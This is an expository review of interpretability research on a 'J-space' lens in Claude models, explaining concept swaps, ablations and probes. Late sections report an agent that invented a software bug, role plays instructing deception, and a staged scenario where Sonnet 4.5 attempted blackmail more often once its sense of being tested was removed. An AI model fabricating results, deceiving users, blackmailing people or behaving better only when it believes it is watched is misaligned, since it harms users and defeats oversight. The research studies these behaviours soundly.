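Suppose, for example, that activations have two dimensions, that $p=(3,1)$, and that the J-lens vector for "verb" is $(0,1)$. Then $p_\perp=(3,0)$. If an instruction adds $(0,2)$ to the activation, it strengthens only the word "verb". The original probe's output rises by 2, and the new probe's output doesn't change. If a real verb adds $(3,0)$, both outputs rise by 9 and the word "verb" gets no stronger.

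The measurements on Sonnet 4.5 look much like this. The table gives the changes, in standard deviations, from the level without an instruction to imagine anything.

| | Name of the property in the J-lens | Probe for the property outside the J-space |
|---|---|---|
| The model is told to imagine the property | Typically rises by several | Stays within about one |
| The text really has the property | Rises in some categories but not others | Rises by three to six |

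Psychologists call this kind of pattern a double dissociation. The second row shows that real examples moved the probe a good deal, so the first row can't be explained by a probe too weak to register anything. For example, a sentence that was really in the past tense raised the probe's reading by six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the lens's list. A single quantity that both instruments measured with different sensitivity couldn't produce both rows.

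It is less clear that imagining contributes much to this result, because an instruction to imagine Python contains the word "Python", and in the phrasing study merely mentioning a concept was usually enough to bring it into the lens. A prompt that mentions Python without asking the model to imagine anything would be a useful comparison. The two measurements differ in either case, but the instruction would be evidence that the model can control what it represents only if it had a larger effect than a mention alone.

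A bigger problem is that the contrasting real examples, such as Python and JavaScript code or "house" and "HOUSE", consist largely of different tokens. A probe trained on these examples probably measures the tokens to some extent, and no instruction can change those. It might stay at baseline even if the model did reinterpret the text. A fairer test would use words like "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Researchers could build the probe from "the run" and "they run", then give the model "run" in a context that allows both readings and tell it which one to imagine. The token would be the same throughout, so the probe would have to measure how the model interprets it.

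A shift "within about one standard deviation" also need not be zero. If the texts vary as much as they do without the instruction, an average over 24 of them is uncertain by only about $1/\sqrt{24}\approx 0.2$ standard deviations. A consistent shift of half a standard deviation would therefore be real, though small compared with the effect of an actual verb or past tense.

This result is compatible with the copying experiments, in which an instruction to think about aquariums clearly strengthened the concept vector for aquariums, although such vectors lie almost entirely outside the J-space. A vector with 6.5% of its variance in the J-space has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.065}\approx 0.25$ with its own J-space component. If an instruction changed only that component, the measured strength of the concept would still rise by about a quarter of the change. The copying results therefore fit instructions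 that act mainly on the J-space, but they also fit instructions that act on everything. Removing the J-space component from each concept vector and repeating the measurement would show which is the case.

### Features inside and outside the J-space

The experiments so far concern a few properties that researchers picked out. For a broader survey, Gurnee and colleagues used the sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features. For a feature with direction $d$, they computed a score $s_w = v_w \cdot d$ for every token $w$, where $v_w$ is the token's J-lens vector. They then measured how sharply the scores are peaked, using the excess kurtosis

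$$\kappa = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_w\,(s_w-\bar s)^4}{\big(\operatorname{mean}_w\,(s_w-\bar s)^2\big)^2} - 3.$$

This is zero for a bell curve and large if a few tokens score far higher than the rest. A high value means that the feature lies close to a small number of J-lens vectors.

One feature with a high value ($\kappa=20.9$) has "limit" in several spellings and languages at the top of its list. It activates on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model isn't about to write "limit". Features that only promote the next token also have high values, so the researchers excluded any feature whose top ten words included the actual next token in more than 10% of its strongest activations.

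The features that remain, at most about 15% of the dictionary, activate more strongly than average but less often, at least in the second half of the workspace layers. The features for countdown loops ($\kappa=0.3$), section headings in academic papers ($0.3$) and page ranges ($0.5$) are at the other end of the scale. Their top words in the lens are unrelated to what the features seem to represent. Gurnee and colleagues describe this end as dominated by syntax and bookkeeping, and they support this with examples rather than a count of features by type.

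The definition of $\kappa$ partly explains why grammatical features get low values. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a feature that raises the scores of ten words equally and leaves the rest alone has $\kappa\approx 995$, while one that raises 2,000 words equally has a $\kappa$ of only 0.25. A feature that makes an adjective more likely to come next has to favour thousands of words, so its $\kappa$ is low however important it is. The J-lens vector for "adjective" favours only that word, so it helps the model talk about grammar but does little to help it write grammatically.

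A feature for an idea without a short name can also have a low value, because its effect is spread over many tokens. The other 85% or more of the features are therefore not necessarily grammatical.

Another part of the same work suggests how a model can use a property without its name. Transcoders are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP layer with a dictionary of features, each with one direction it reads and another it writes. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to both directions. One feature reads the word for water in several languages together with common French words such as "avec" and "dans", and writes the beginning of "eau". Similar features produce the French words for love and game.

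In the reported readouts for these features, the information that the text is French appears as ordinary French words, without the label "French". A model could similarly represent an upcoming adjective as a tendency towards adjectives. The paired-question experiment's count of "adjective" and "adj" would miss this even if the list of top words were full of adjectives. It would be simple to search the top words for adjectives as well.

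Dialect is an example of a property that leads to a concept with a name. In one attention head, the J-lens suggests that British spellings such as "colour" act as the query and that Commonwealth countries mentioned earlier act as keys. The head carries forward words like "Australian" and "Canadian". The researchers speculate that this helps the model work out a speaker's nationality when a text has several speakers. If so, the model uses the spelling to retrieve a concept it can readily put into words.

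### Which representation the model uses for grammar

The earlier debate distinguished information that a network encodes from information it uses. The 2026 experiments add a distinction in form between having a property available and having its name ready. Gurnee and colleagues point to a similar finding by Bogdan and Lindsey about the names and traits of people and other entities. Models represented a fact about an entity in one form while the text was about that entity and in another form afterwards. They could answer explicit questions only from the first form.

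The older work, however, has more direct evidence that a model uses the part of speech. Elazar and colleagues removed it from BERT's representations, and BERT then failed at predicting words. In the paired-question experiment, the evidence that Sonnet 4.5 used the part of speech is that it produced a suitable word. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't identify which representation the model used. The obvious candidate is the probe component outside the J-space, $p_\perp$, and removing it from the activations would test this. If the model relies on $p_\perp$, it should then write words of the wrong part of speech more often. Removing the J-lens vector for "adjective" should instead make the model worse at naming the part of speech but have little effect on the next word.

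In the closest experiment, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named when asked, but the model still wrote in Spanish. In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token, across a band of layers. Sonnet 4.5 then did about as well as before on CoLA, a test of telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Anthropic's summary for general readers lists correct grammar among the things that don't involve the J-space.

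The CoLA result also suggests that a model doesn't need the J-space for every question about grammar. Judging a sentence acceptable is a kind of report about its grammar, but the model can do it without naming a part of speech or a tense. The removal also spared any word among the ten most likely next tokens, so the words for the verdict were probably not removed. The model may need the J-space only when the answer requires the name of a category or when it has to work something out from that name.

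## Experiments that replace or remove an unspoken concept

While Sonnet 4.5 copies a sentence about a painting, "orange" tops the readout's list, but this doesn't show whether the model needs the concept of the fruit to copy the sentence. A correct copy doesn't show this either, because it doesn't reveal which parts of the activations produced it.

Anthropic compares a concept that is present but idle to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Researchers can test whether a concept affects the model's answer by replacing or removing it. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the concept, but only if the intervention really took it away, which is hard to check.

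Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the readout just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the representation of soccer with the one for rugby, the model named rugby as the sport it had thought of. If the readout had only reflected a choice made elsewhere in the network, the model would still have answered "Soccer".

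### The swap, step by step

A swap starts from two J-lens vectors, $v_s$ for the concept to take out (the source) and $v_t$ for the concept to put in (the target). Side by side, they form a matrix with two columns, $V=[v_s\; v_t]$. For an activation $h$, the calculation is

$$c = V^{+}h,\qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c)-c).$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. Multiplying $h$ by $V^{+}$ gives $c_s$ and $c_t$, the amounts of the two vectors whose sum comes closest to $h$. The function $\sigma$ swaps these two numbers. The last step subtracts the old amounts of the vectors from $h$ and adds the swapped ones. Any part of $h$ perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

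Suppose activations have three dimensions, the vector for "spider" is $(1,0,0)$, the vector for "ant" is $(0.6,0.8,0)$, and the activation is $h=(5,0,2)$. This activation contains 5 units of "spider" and none of "ant", so $c=(5,0)$ and $\sigma(c)=(0,5)$. The result is

$$h' = (5,0,2) - 5\,(1,0,0) + 5\,(0.6,0.8,0) = (3,4,2).$$

The third number stands for everything else the model represents at that token, and it is still 2.

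The method needs the pseudoinverse because J-lens vectors for related words overlap. The inner product of $h$ with the "ant" vector is 3, but that comes entirely from the overlap with "spider". If a researcher treated the 3 as the amount of "ant" and swapped it with the 5 for "spider", the activation would end up with 3 units of "spider" and only 2 of "ant".

With two vectors, the formula simplifies to

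$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s).$$

The size of the change therefore depends on the difference between the amounts of source and target in the activation. If the activation contained little of either, the swap has almost no effect, even if the concept is important to the model. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes double the strength of the swap, which in this example would leave −5 units of "spider" and 10 of "ant".

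Researchers usually swap the concept at every token and across a band of layers. Otherwise, a later layer could recompute the original concept from the prompt, or attention could retrieve it from an earlier token.

Ablation is simpler than a swap because it only sets the activation's projection onto a J-lens vector to zero. A swap is usually more informative because researchers can predict the particular new answer it should produce. General damage to a model might stop it from saying that a spider has 8 legs, but would be unlikely to make it say 6, the correct number for an ant.

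### Answers that depend on an unspoken concept

Sonnet 4.5's top answer to the prompt about the animal that spins webs changed from 8 to 6 after Gurnee and colleagues replaced the unspoken concept "spider" with "ant".

A repeat of the test used 50 two-step prompts with known intermediate concepts. For each prompt, the replacement was chosen at random from the same category as the original concept, and the swap succeeded if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded on 54% of trials in Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With only 50 prompts, this gap is weak evidence that larger models depend more on such concepts.

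The vector for "spider" may contain a little of the answer "8", and the vector for "ant" a little of "6", so swapping them could change the answer directly, without the model looking up an ant's legs. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept (the animal, in this example) took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the first swap worked only because the intermediate's vector contained the answer, both should take effect at the same depth.

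Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, considers a related possibility in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which he wrote at Anthropic's request. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might combine a general "Frenchness" with "is a capital city" to get Paris, without first identifying a country and then looking up its capital. Swapping "France" would still change the answer, because it would change the Frenchness. But if the model worked this way, swapping "Paris" should work about as well in the same layers, and in Sonnet 4.5 it doesn't. Nanda finds this argument persuasive. He also reports reproducing the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, though there the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts he looked at.

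The objection is about how the model gets from champagne to Paris. Even if Nanda's alternative were right for some prompts, the model would still be using something about France that it never writes, but in one step instead of two.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested which part of the concept matters. They built a probe for each intermediate concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. They split each probe into a part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10 to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. Then they ran swaps on 90 two-step prompts.

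| What they swapped | How often the answer followed |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The part of the probe inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the concept's J-space amounts held at their original values | 6% |

The last row suggests that the larger part of the representation affects the answer mainly by changing what later layers write into the J-space. So for these questions, the model mostly uses the concept in the form it could also put into words.

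Other examples involve plans and calculations instead of facts. In one, the model was asked to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "night". Its readout contained "fight" at the start of the second line, and it then wrote "the coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the model was using the planned rhyme before writing it.

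Another prompt contained a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and a statement that the last outcome had made the model either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat or switch and reply with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the readout contained words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, although both versions mentioned both strategies. Swapping the two sets of words reversed the choice in both versions. Nanda says he has basically no good alternative explanation for this.

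The calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 allows an even more precise test, because the same number can be inserted at different steps. Sonnet 4.5 answers 49, and its activations contain 21 and 42 along the way. Replacing 42 with 63 changed the top answer to 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133 (63 × 2 + 7). If inserting 63 had only pushed the model towards saying something similar, it would have had the same effect at both steps.

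Not every number in the sum gave this result when swapped. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, and swapping the 7 made the expected answer more likely, but not the most likely. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens outside the J-space.

### Present in the readout but unused

The language experiment shows that a model can need a concept for one answer but not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task with passages whose language is obvious but never stated. In the example with a Spanish passage, they replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" at the question's tokens.

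| Task | Original answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Use the language to answer another question | García Márquez (a famous author), "Hola" (hello), peseta (the currency before the euro) | Victor Hugo, "Bonjour", franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a foreign sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks. Answers in the first two tasks changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while the swap had little effect on the other two. Dehaene and colleagues remark that neuroscientists can only dream of exchanging a conscious content this way.

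The comparison between tasks makes the result convincing. If the swap had been tried only on the continuation, its failure might have meant that the vectors for "Spanish" and "French" were poor or that the swap was too weak. But the same swap changed the named language and the author, so it was strong enough to affect the output when the model relied on that representation.

The two unchanged answers are limited evidence. The swap covered only the tokens of the question, so the model could still have picked up the language from the tokens of the passage and continued in Spanish. The result shows that the continuation didn't need "Spanish" on the question's tokens, but it may have needed the concept elsewhere.

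The task with the foreign sentence has a different weakness. In the example, a French sentence interrupts the Spanish passage, so the activations might contain both "Spanish" and "French". If they do, swapping the amounts of the two would leave both present, and a model that checked for two different languages would still correctly answer "Yes". Removing both names, or swapping "Spanish" for a language that doesn't occur in the passage, would be a better test.

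### Brought in only when the question calls for it

"Spanish" appeared whether or not the task called for it, but the number of characters in a line behaved differently. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model 11 passages with line breaks at a regular width and asked it to continue the passage, state the width, or give only the first letter of the width written as a word. They counted the tokens where a two-digit number or a number word was among the top three in the readout. They also used a swap to replace every count in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties.

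| Task | Numbers in the readout, all passages | Answer in one example | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage with line breaks | Essentially none | Breaks the line at about the right width | Same width |
| State the width | Some | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the width | Most | F | S |

The model performed all three tasks correctly on nearly every passage, so it had information about the width in each task. A number appeared in the J-space only when the question required one. Dehaene and colleagues interpret this as the same information moving from automatic processing into an accessible form on demand.

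The first-letter task is one of the clearest cases of an unspoken concept that a model uses. The model never writes the number, but the letter depends on it. (The swap should turn 46 into 66, and the answer was 65. Since the readout for a line often includes several neighbouring numbers, an error of one isn't surprising.)

In the line-break experiment, the fact that the width stayed the same after the swap adds little evidence beyond the readout. If the activations contain almost no "forty-six", there is almost nothing to swap, so the formula gives only a tiny change whether or not the model would respond to a larger one. Better evidence is that the model broke its lines correctly while no number was prominent. It evidently tracked the width in some other form, much as it can choose an adjective without the word "adjective" being prominent.

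### Removing much of the J-space at once

Each swap replaces one concept that the researchers picked in advance. Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors, which left judgements of grammar intact, gives a broader view of what the J-space contributes. Gurnee and colleagues tried this removal at three strengths, which differ in how many layers they cover.

At the greatest strength, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to near zero. The model still did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. It did much worse on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets, falling well below the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps replace some of what the model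 would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

According to Anthropic's summary, recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space. But performance fell sharply on some tasks, including TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Perhaps many of these questions require an inference before the recall, or perhaps recognising the right answer in a list is less demanding than producing it.

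On ordinary text, most of the model's predictions changed much less than on the two-step questions. Where they did change, the model had often relied on something the text implied, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without the J-space vectors, it wrote a fluent but more generic continuation. So unspoken concepts can affect what the model writes even when it isn't answering a question or solving a puzzle.

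This method also removes only the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token, and most activations contain more than ten active ones. If the model still succeeds at a task after the removal, it didn't need those ten, but it may have used weaker ones.

### Concepts that nobody asked for

In the experiments so far, the prompt or the task gave the model a reason to represent the concept, but some unspoken concepts look more like reactions. Gurnee and colleagues first asked Sonnet 4.5 to make choices with no agreed right answer, such as between better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then began its reply with a commitment to the option it had rejected, and let it continue.

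When the researchers committed the model to the option it had rejected, "BUT" in capitals was strong in the readout right after the words "Option A" or "Option B". It was much weaker in the base model and when the model was committed to the option it preferred. The model hardly ever objected in its reply. It argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases and ended its turn in 11%. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences.

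The model could contradict the opening of its reply. When the opening contained a factual error or attributed an implausible preference to someone else, the model almost always corrected itself or stopped. It argued for the incorrect option only 3% of the time.

"BUT" therefore appears to have little influence on which side the model takes. Gurnee and colleagues did not report removing it, so it could still have smaller effects, such as making the argument more hesitant or causing some of the cases where the model stopped early. Removing "BUT" and comparing the tone of the arguments and the rate of early endings would test for both effects.

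In a different experiment, the ethical terms clearly did affect behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether they could change what a model silently considers by training what it would say if asked. They had Haiku 4.5 work on ten thousand task prompts, stopped it partway through each, and added a question such as whether there were principles it should be thinking about. The model wrote a reflection with the help of excerpts from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out the company's principles for Claude. They then trained it to produce such reflections without the excerpts. The training rewarded only the text of the reflection, not the model's behaviour in the task.

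In the tests that followed, nobody asked the model to reflect, and it wrote no reflections. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and made one up. The model had to summarise the agent's progress, and another model scored the summary from 0 if it openly admitted making up the bug to 1 if it presented the bug as real. A second test, also scored from 0 to 1, used 100 role plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user.

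After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more prominent in the readout before the model began its answer. The researchers removed the vectors for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second.

| Average score (lower is more honest) | Before training | After training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs, nothing removed | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Invented bugs, ethical words removed | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
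| Role plays, nothing removed | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Role plays, ethical words removed | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

In the test with invented bugs, nearly all the improvement disappeared. In the role plays, removing the words also made the untrained model more deceptive, and about three quarters of the gap between the two models remained. Most of the training's effect in the role plays must therefore come from something else, perhaps words that were not on the list.

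The untrained model's score stayed at 0.25, which is some evidence that removing 176 vectors doesn't cause general damage. However, the words those vectors represent were less prominent in the untrained model, so removing them probably changed its activations less. A better control would be to remove unrelated but equally prominent words from the trained model.

A model's unspoken recognition that it is being tested can also affect its behaviour. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its activations, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

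### What a failed swap can prove

About 30% of the two-step swaps in Sonnet 4.5 failed, but a failed swap does not show that the concept was unneeded. In a larger experiment, Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts such as "the capital of France is", with four questions about each country, month, animal or number word, and swapped the named thing for another. The swap from "France" to "China" produced the Chinese capital, language and continent. However, only 76 of the 192 swaps succeeded, even though the answers depended on the named thing.

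The success rate depended strongly on the category. Swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries, in some of those with months, rarely with animals, and in none of 48 with number words. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total number of successes from 76 to 101. When a swap failed, the model usually gave its original answer, but the expected new answer often appeared lower in its list of predictions. In those cases the swap had an effect, but it was too weak to change the top answer.

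The best predictor of success was how strongly the model represented the original concept before the swap, measured by the cosine similarity with its J-lens vector. Number words had the lowest values. Strength matters partly because of the swap formula, which changes little when the original concept is weakly represented. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the results with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that the J-lens vectors for number words don't capture. The failed swaps alone don't show which explanation is right. The vectors for numbers do sometimes matter, since swapping 42 for 63 in the sum changed the answer as predicted.

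In at least one case, a swap fails although the model uses the concept. Asked for the nationality of the composer of Swan Lake, Sonnet 4.5 answers "Russian". "Tchaikovsky" is several tokens long, and swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" didn't change the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues used the template lens, which has vectors for whole words, swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the answer to "German". A researcher using only the J-lens might have concluded that the model didn't need to identify the composer.

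Removing a concept has a similar problem. Nanda expects a J-lens ablation to remove only a fraction of the concept, because the vector is an approximation. Researchers can compensate by pushing the activation further in the opposite direction, but this also amplifies any error in the vector and may disturb the model in ways unrelated to the concept.

If a concept is removed perfectly and the model still gives the same answer, the model doesn't need the concept for that answer, but may still use the concept in ordinary runs. It may have a second way of reaching the answer that it relies on when the concept is missing.

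A null result is most convincing when the same intervention, on the same tokens, changes a different answer. The language experiment meets this condition, but the attempt to swap number words does not. Small samples also limit what a null result can rule out. If none of eight passages changes, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of change extends to about 32%, and with 11 passages it extends to about 26%. Measuring the probabilities of the words, and not only whether the top answer changed, would reveal smaller effects.

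### Held concepts in the copying task

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports no experiment that removes a held concept, such as the citrus fruits, while the model copies a sentence and then checks whether the copy changes. Calling the fruits "unneeded" for copying is therefore an inference from the task.

The inference is reasonable, since the correct copy is the same whether or not the model represents the fruit. But the representation may still have an effect when it is present. The model has to keep the fruit out of the copy, and in the avoidance experiment the early representation of "France" helped the model not to say "France". Removing "orange" could therefore conceivably make fruit words slightly more likely to appear in the copy.

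To test this, researchers could remove "orange", "lemon" and similar words on the copied tokens and record the probability of each correct token. They would compare the result with that of an equally large removal of unrelated words. If the probabilities stayed the same, they would still need to check that the removal had worked, for example by asking the model afterwards what it had been thinking about.

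The table sorts the main cases by whether the concept is in the J-space, whether the model says it, and whether the answer needs it.

| Case | In the J-space? | Spoken? | Needed for the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spider", when giving the number of legs | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Spanish", when naming the language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Spanish", when naming an author | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Spanish", when continuing the passage | Yes | No | No, at least on the tokens of the question |
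| Line width, when giving its first letter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Line width, when breaking lines | Essentially absent | No | Not as a number word |
| "Adjective", when supplying one | Not prominent | No | Apparently not as a word; no removal reported |
| "France", when told to avoid it | Yes | Rarely | It helps, in the early workspace layers |
| "BUT", after a choice the model disprefers | Yes | Hardly ever | No removal reported; the model usually argues the other way |
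| Ethical words, after reflection training | Yes | No reflection written | For most of the gain with invented bugs, and less in the role plays |
| Citrus fruits, when copying a sentence | Yes | No | Presumably not, judging by the task; no removal reported |

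## Whether unspoken concepts are computation the answer does not need

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 copies the sentence about the crooked painting, "orange" is at the top of its lens readout, so the model seems to do more work than the copy requires. One interpretation is that the model computes "orange" even though nothing it goes on to write depends on it.

Let $h$ be the activations on the copied tokens, and let $h_{-c}$ be the same activations with the concept $c$ removed. The concept is unneeded for an output $Y$ if

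$$P(Y \mid h_{-c}) = P(Y \mid h).$$

Under this definition, whether a concept is needed depends on the output. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was not needed, at least on the question's tokens, but it was needed when the model named an author. The interpretation can't cover all unspoken concepts, because replacing "spider" changed the number of legs the model gave. It is most plausible for held concepts, which researchers choose because they are unrelated to the text.

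There are reasons to expect a model to do some computation its answer does not need. A transformer runs the same layers at every token, so it has spare capacity where the next token is easy to predict, as it is at "ook". Training also adjusts a model based on the text it predicts or writes, so it has little tendency to remove a representation that never changes the text. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, AI consciousness researchers whom Anthropic invited to comment on the J-space paper, suppose that models acquired accessible representations either because the representations are useful or because they come with other useful abilities. Silently representing oranges could be a by-product of being able to write about oranges on request.

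An experiment on attention heads shows that the lens's contents can change while the model's predicted next word usually stays the same. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the heads that copy J-space content most strongly and faithfully from one token to another, and switched off the top 1% in the workspace layers. At the layers with the largest effect, 67% of the words in the lens's top 25 stayed there, compared with 86% when they switched off the same number of random heads. The model's top prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. They ran this test on ordinary text, so it provides no specific evidence about held concepts.

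Later layers probably do respond to a held concept, however. Gurnee and colleagues also passed individual vectors through the next MLP layer and measured the size of its output. In the workspace layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did, although a vector may have a different effect when it is part of a full activation. A more defensible interpretation is that later layers respond to "orange" in ways that don't affect the copied text.

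Some of the alternatives are compatible with this version. For example, priming explains where a concept comes from, but the answer may still not need that concept. Storage and self-monitoring, however, would give the concept a function.

### Priming and compliance

If a model holds a concept only because reading the prompt primed it, mentioning the concept should work as well as an instruction to think about it. This was nearly true of the Claude models, where a bare mention brought the target concept into the lens on most trials and an instruction to focus on it added little to that rate. Priming does not explain as well why prompts containing the same word had different effects. The target appeared less often when the prompt called it irrelevant, and in 11 of 25 open models its strength closely followed a requested intensity from 1 to 4. Priming therefore probably accounts for much of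 a held concept's presence, while the wording of the request adjusts its strength.

Explaining the silent sum as priming requires a broader notion of priming, since "seven" is not in the prompt. A model may evaluate any simple expression it reads, whether or not it is asked to. "Seven" would then result from reading the prompt, as an associated word does, except that the model has to calculate it.

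Another objection is that the concept isn't surplus, because the user asked for it. "Copy this sentence and think about citrus fruits" has two parts, and a model that only copied the sentence would fail at one of them. If the model is following both parts, the concept should change with the instruction while the text stays the same, as it does in the experiments with graded intensity. But under either interpretation, removing the citrus concept should leave the copy unchanged. The interpretations differ over whether thinking about citrus fruits counts as part of the task, and no measurement of the copy can settle that.

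Ordinary training evaluates only text, so it can't directly reward a model for silently thinking about oranges. The ability to do so must come from something that does affect text. In the Olmo models, most of this ability developed while they were learning to predict text, before any training as an assistant. So even if the model is complying, its ability to comply may be a by-product.

Nanda writes in his commentary that he was "pretty surprised" that these instructions work, and especially that "think about X" makes a concept more prominent than "don't think about X". He has no good hypothesis about the mechanism. His team tried to reproduce the effect on Qwen 3.6 27B, with what he calls moderate success.

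### Storage for later tokens

A concept that the present token doesn't need may be useful later. Training can reward this kind of preparation because it adds up the prediction errors at all positions. If $\mathcal{L}_{t'}$ is the error at position $t'$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the total, the training signal for an activation at position $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = \sum_{t' \ge t} \left(\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{t'}}{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}.$$

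The term with $t'=t$ favours whatever helps predict the next token. The other terms favour whatever helps predictions at later positions, which can read the activation through attention. Suppose computing a feature at one token raises the error at that token by 0.01 but lowers it by 0.02 at each of three later tokens. The total error falls by 0.05, so training favours the feature even though it makes the current prediction slightly worse.

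Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) called this "pre-caching" in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. They contrasted it with a "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, in which a model computes only what helps the present token, and later tokens benefit because they happen to need the same information. To separate the two, they trained models "myopically", blocking the terms with $t'>t$. They found clear pre-caching on artificial data designed to reward preparation. On ordinary text, the results fitted breadcrumbs better, though pre-caching increased with model size. Their models were small by current standards.

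"Orange" at "ook" is hard to explain as a breadcrumb, because it doesn't help to predict "edly". Pre-caching could explain it as a habit that is useful on average. In most text, a topic that someone has just asked for soon comes up again, so it helps to keep that topic available on the tokens in between. The copying prompt would trigger this habit even though the model doesn't need the concept to copy the rest of the sentence.

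Later work offers several examples of preparation. Nanda describes how a model processing "Michael Jordan" retrieves both "basketball" and "Chicago" on the token "Jordan", before later text determines which fact is needed. The rhyme that Sonnet 4.5 planned at the start of a line is another example. Gurnee and colleagues found a third in nine prompts in which a user mentions a recent death while asking about something practical. While the models were still processing the message, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the post-trained model's lens than in the base model's, although both models went on to reply with sympathy. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that post-training lets the model use the user's tokens to prepare its reply, because an assistant no longer has to predict what the user will write next.

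Nanda's team has also found a possible case of a model interpreting text in advance. On ambiguous sentences, Qwen's lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean", especially at punctuation. When the researchers pushed the activations away from these tokens, the model more often missed a pun or failed to continue a rhyme. The result is preliminary, since they tested only two prompts per category and chose prompts where the tokens were prominent.

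The Jacobian lens is well suited to finding stored content because it averages the same derivatives that appear in the training signal above, including those for later positions. Nanda points out that when restricted to the present token, the lens does only slightly better than the logit lens on Gurnee and colleagues' quantitative tests. Most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage therefore comes from including later tokens.

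The most direct evidence that a model can hold an unspoken concept until asked about it comes from an experiment with implanted concepts. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that they might have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it noticed. They also added a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", to the tokens of the user's message. The model named the concept in most trials, and only at the point in its reply where it reported the thought. When the researchers switched off the heads that specialise in copying J-space content, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not lower it.

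This shows that a concept can have no visible effect for many tokens and then determine an answer. But the researchers implanted that concept, at a strength they chose. When they implanted no concept and started the model's reply with a claim to have noticed a thought, the most likely continuation was "elephant", which had already appeared in the lens at a comma in the user's message. This suggests the model may also draw on content that nobody implanted, but this part of the evidence is only a correlation.

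Storage explains some held concepts better than others. The words "citrus fruits" remain in the prompt, where attention can reach them at any time, so a copy of the concept on "ook" adds little. "Seven" is more useful to store, because it saves the model from repeating the calculation. Gurnee and colleagues observe that attention means a language model need not keep renewing its memory. In their lists of words, for example, animals largely disappeared from the lens within a few words after the list switched to colours.

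To test whether the copied tokens store the model's choice of fruit, researchers could ask the model after the copying task which fruit it had thought of. If the tokens store the choice, replacing "orange" with "lemon" on those tokens alone should change the answer. If the model makes up its answer from the prompt when asked, the replacement should have little effect.

### Preparation to speak that stops before the output

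The model may be preparing to write about oranges until something later in the network prevents it. This would explain why the concept appears as a word the model is disposed to say, and why "edly" replaces it in the last layers. Lindsey's results also fit this explanation, since the final layers of the Claude 3 models still contained a trace of the held concept.

The explanation fits less well with Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' finding that an instruction to imagine an object also strengthens vectors built from pictures of it. It also has difficulty with the implanted "lightning". The word does not appear in the earlier part of the reply, and Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that J-lens vectors represent what the model could say under the right conditions, rather than a constant impulse to say it.

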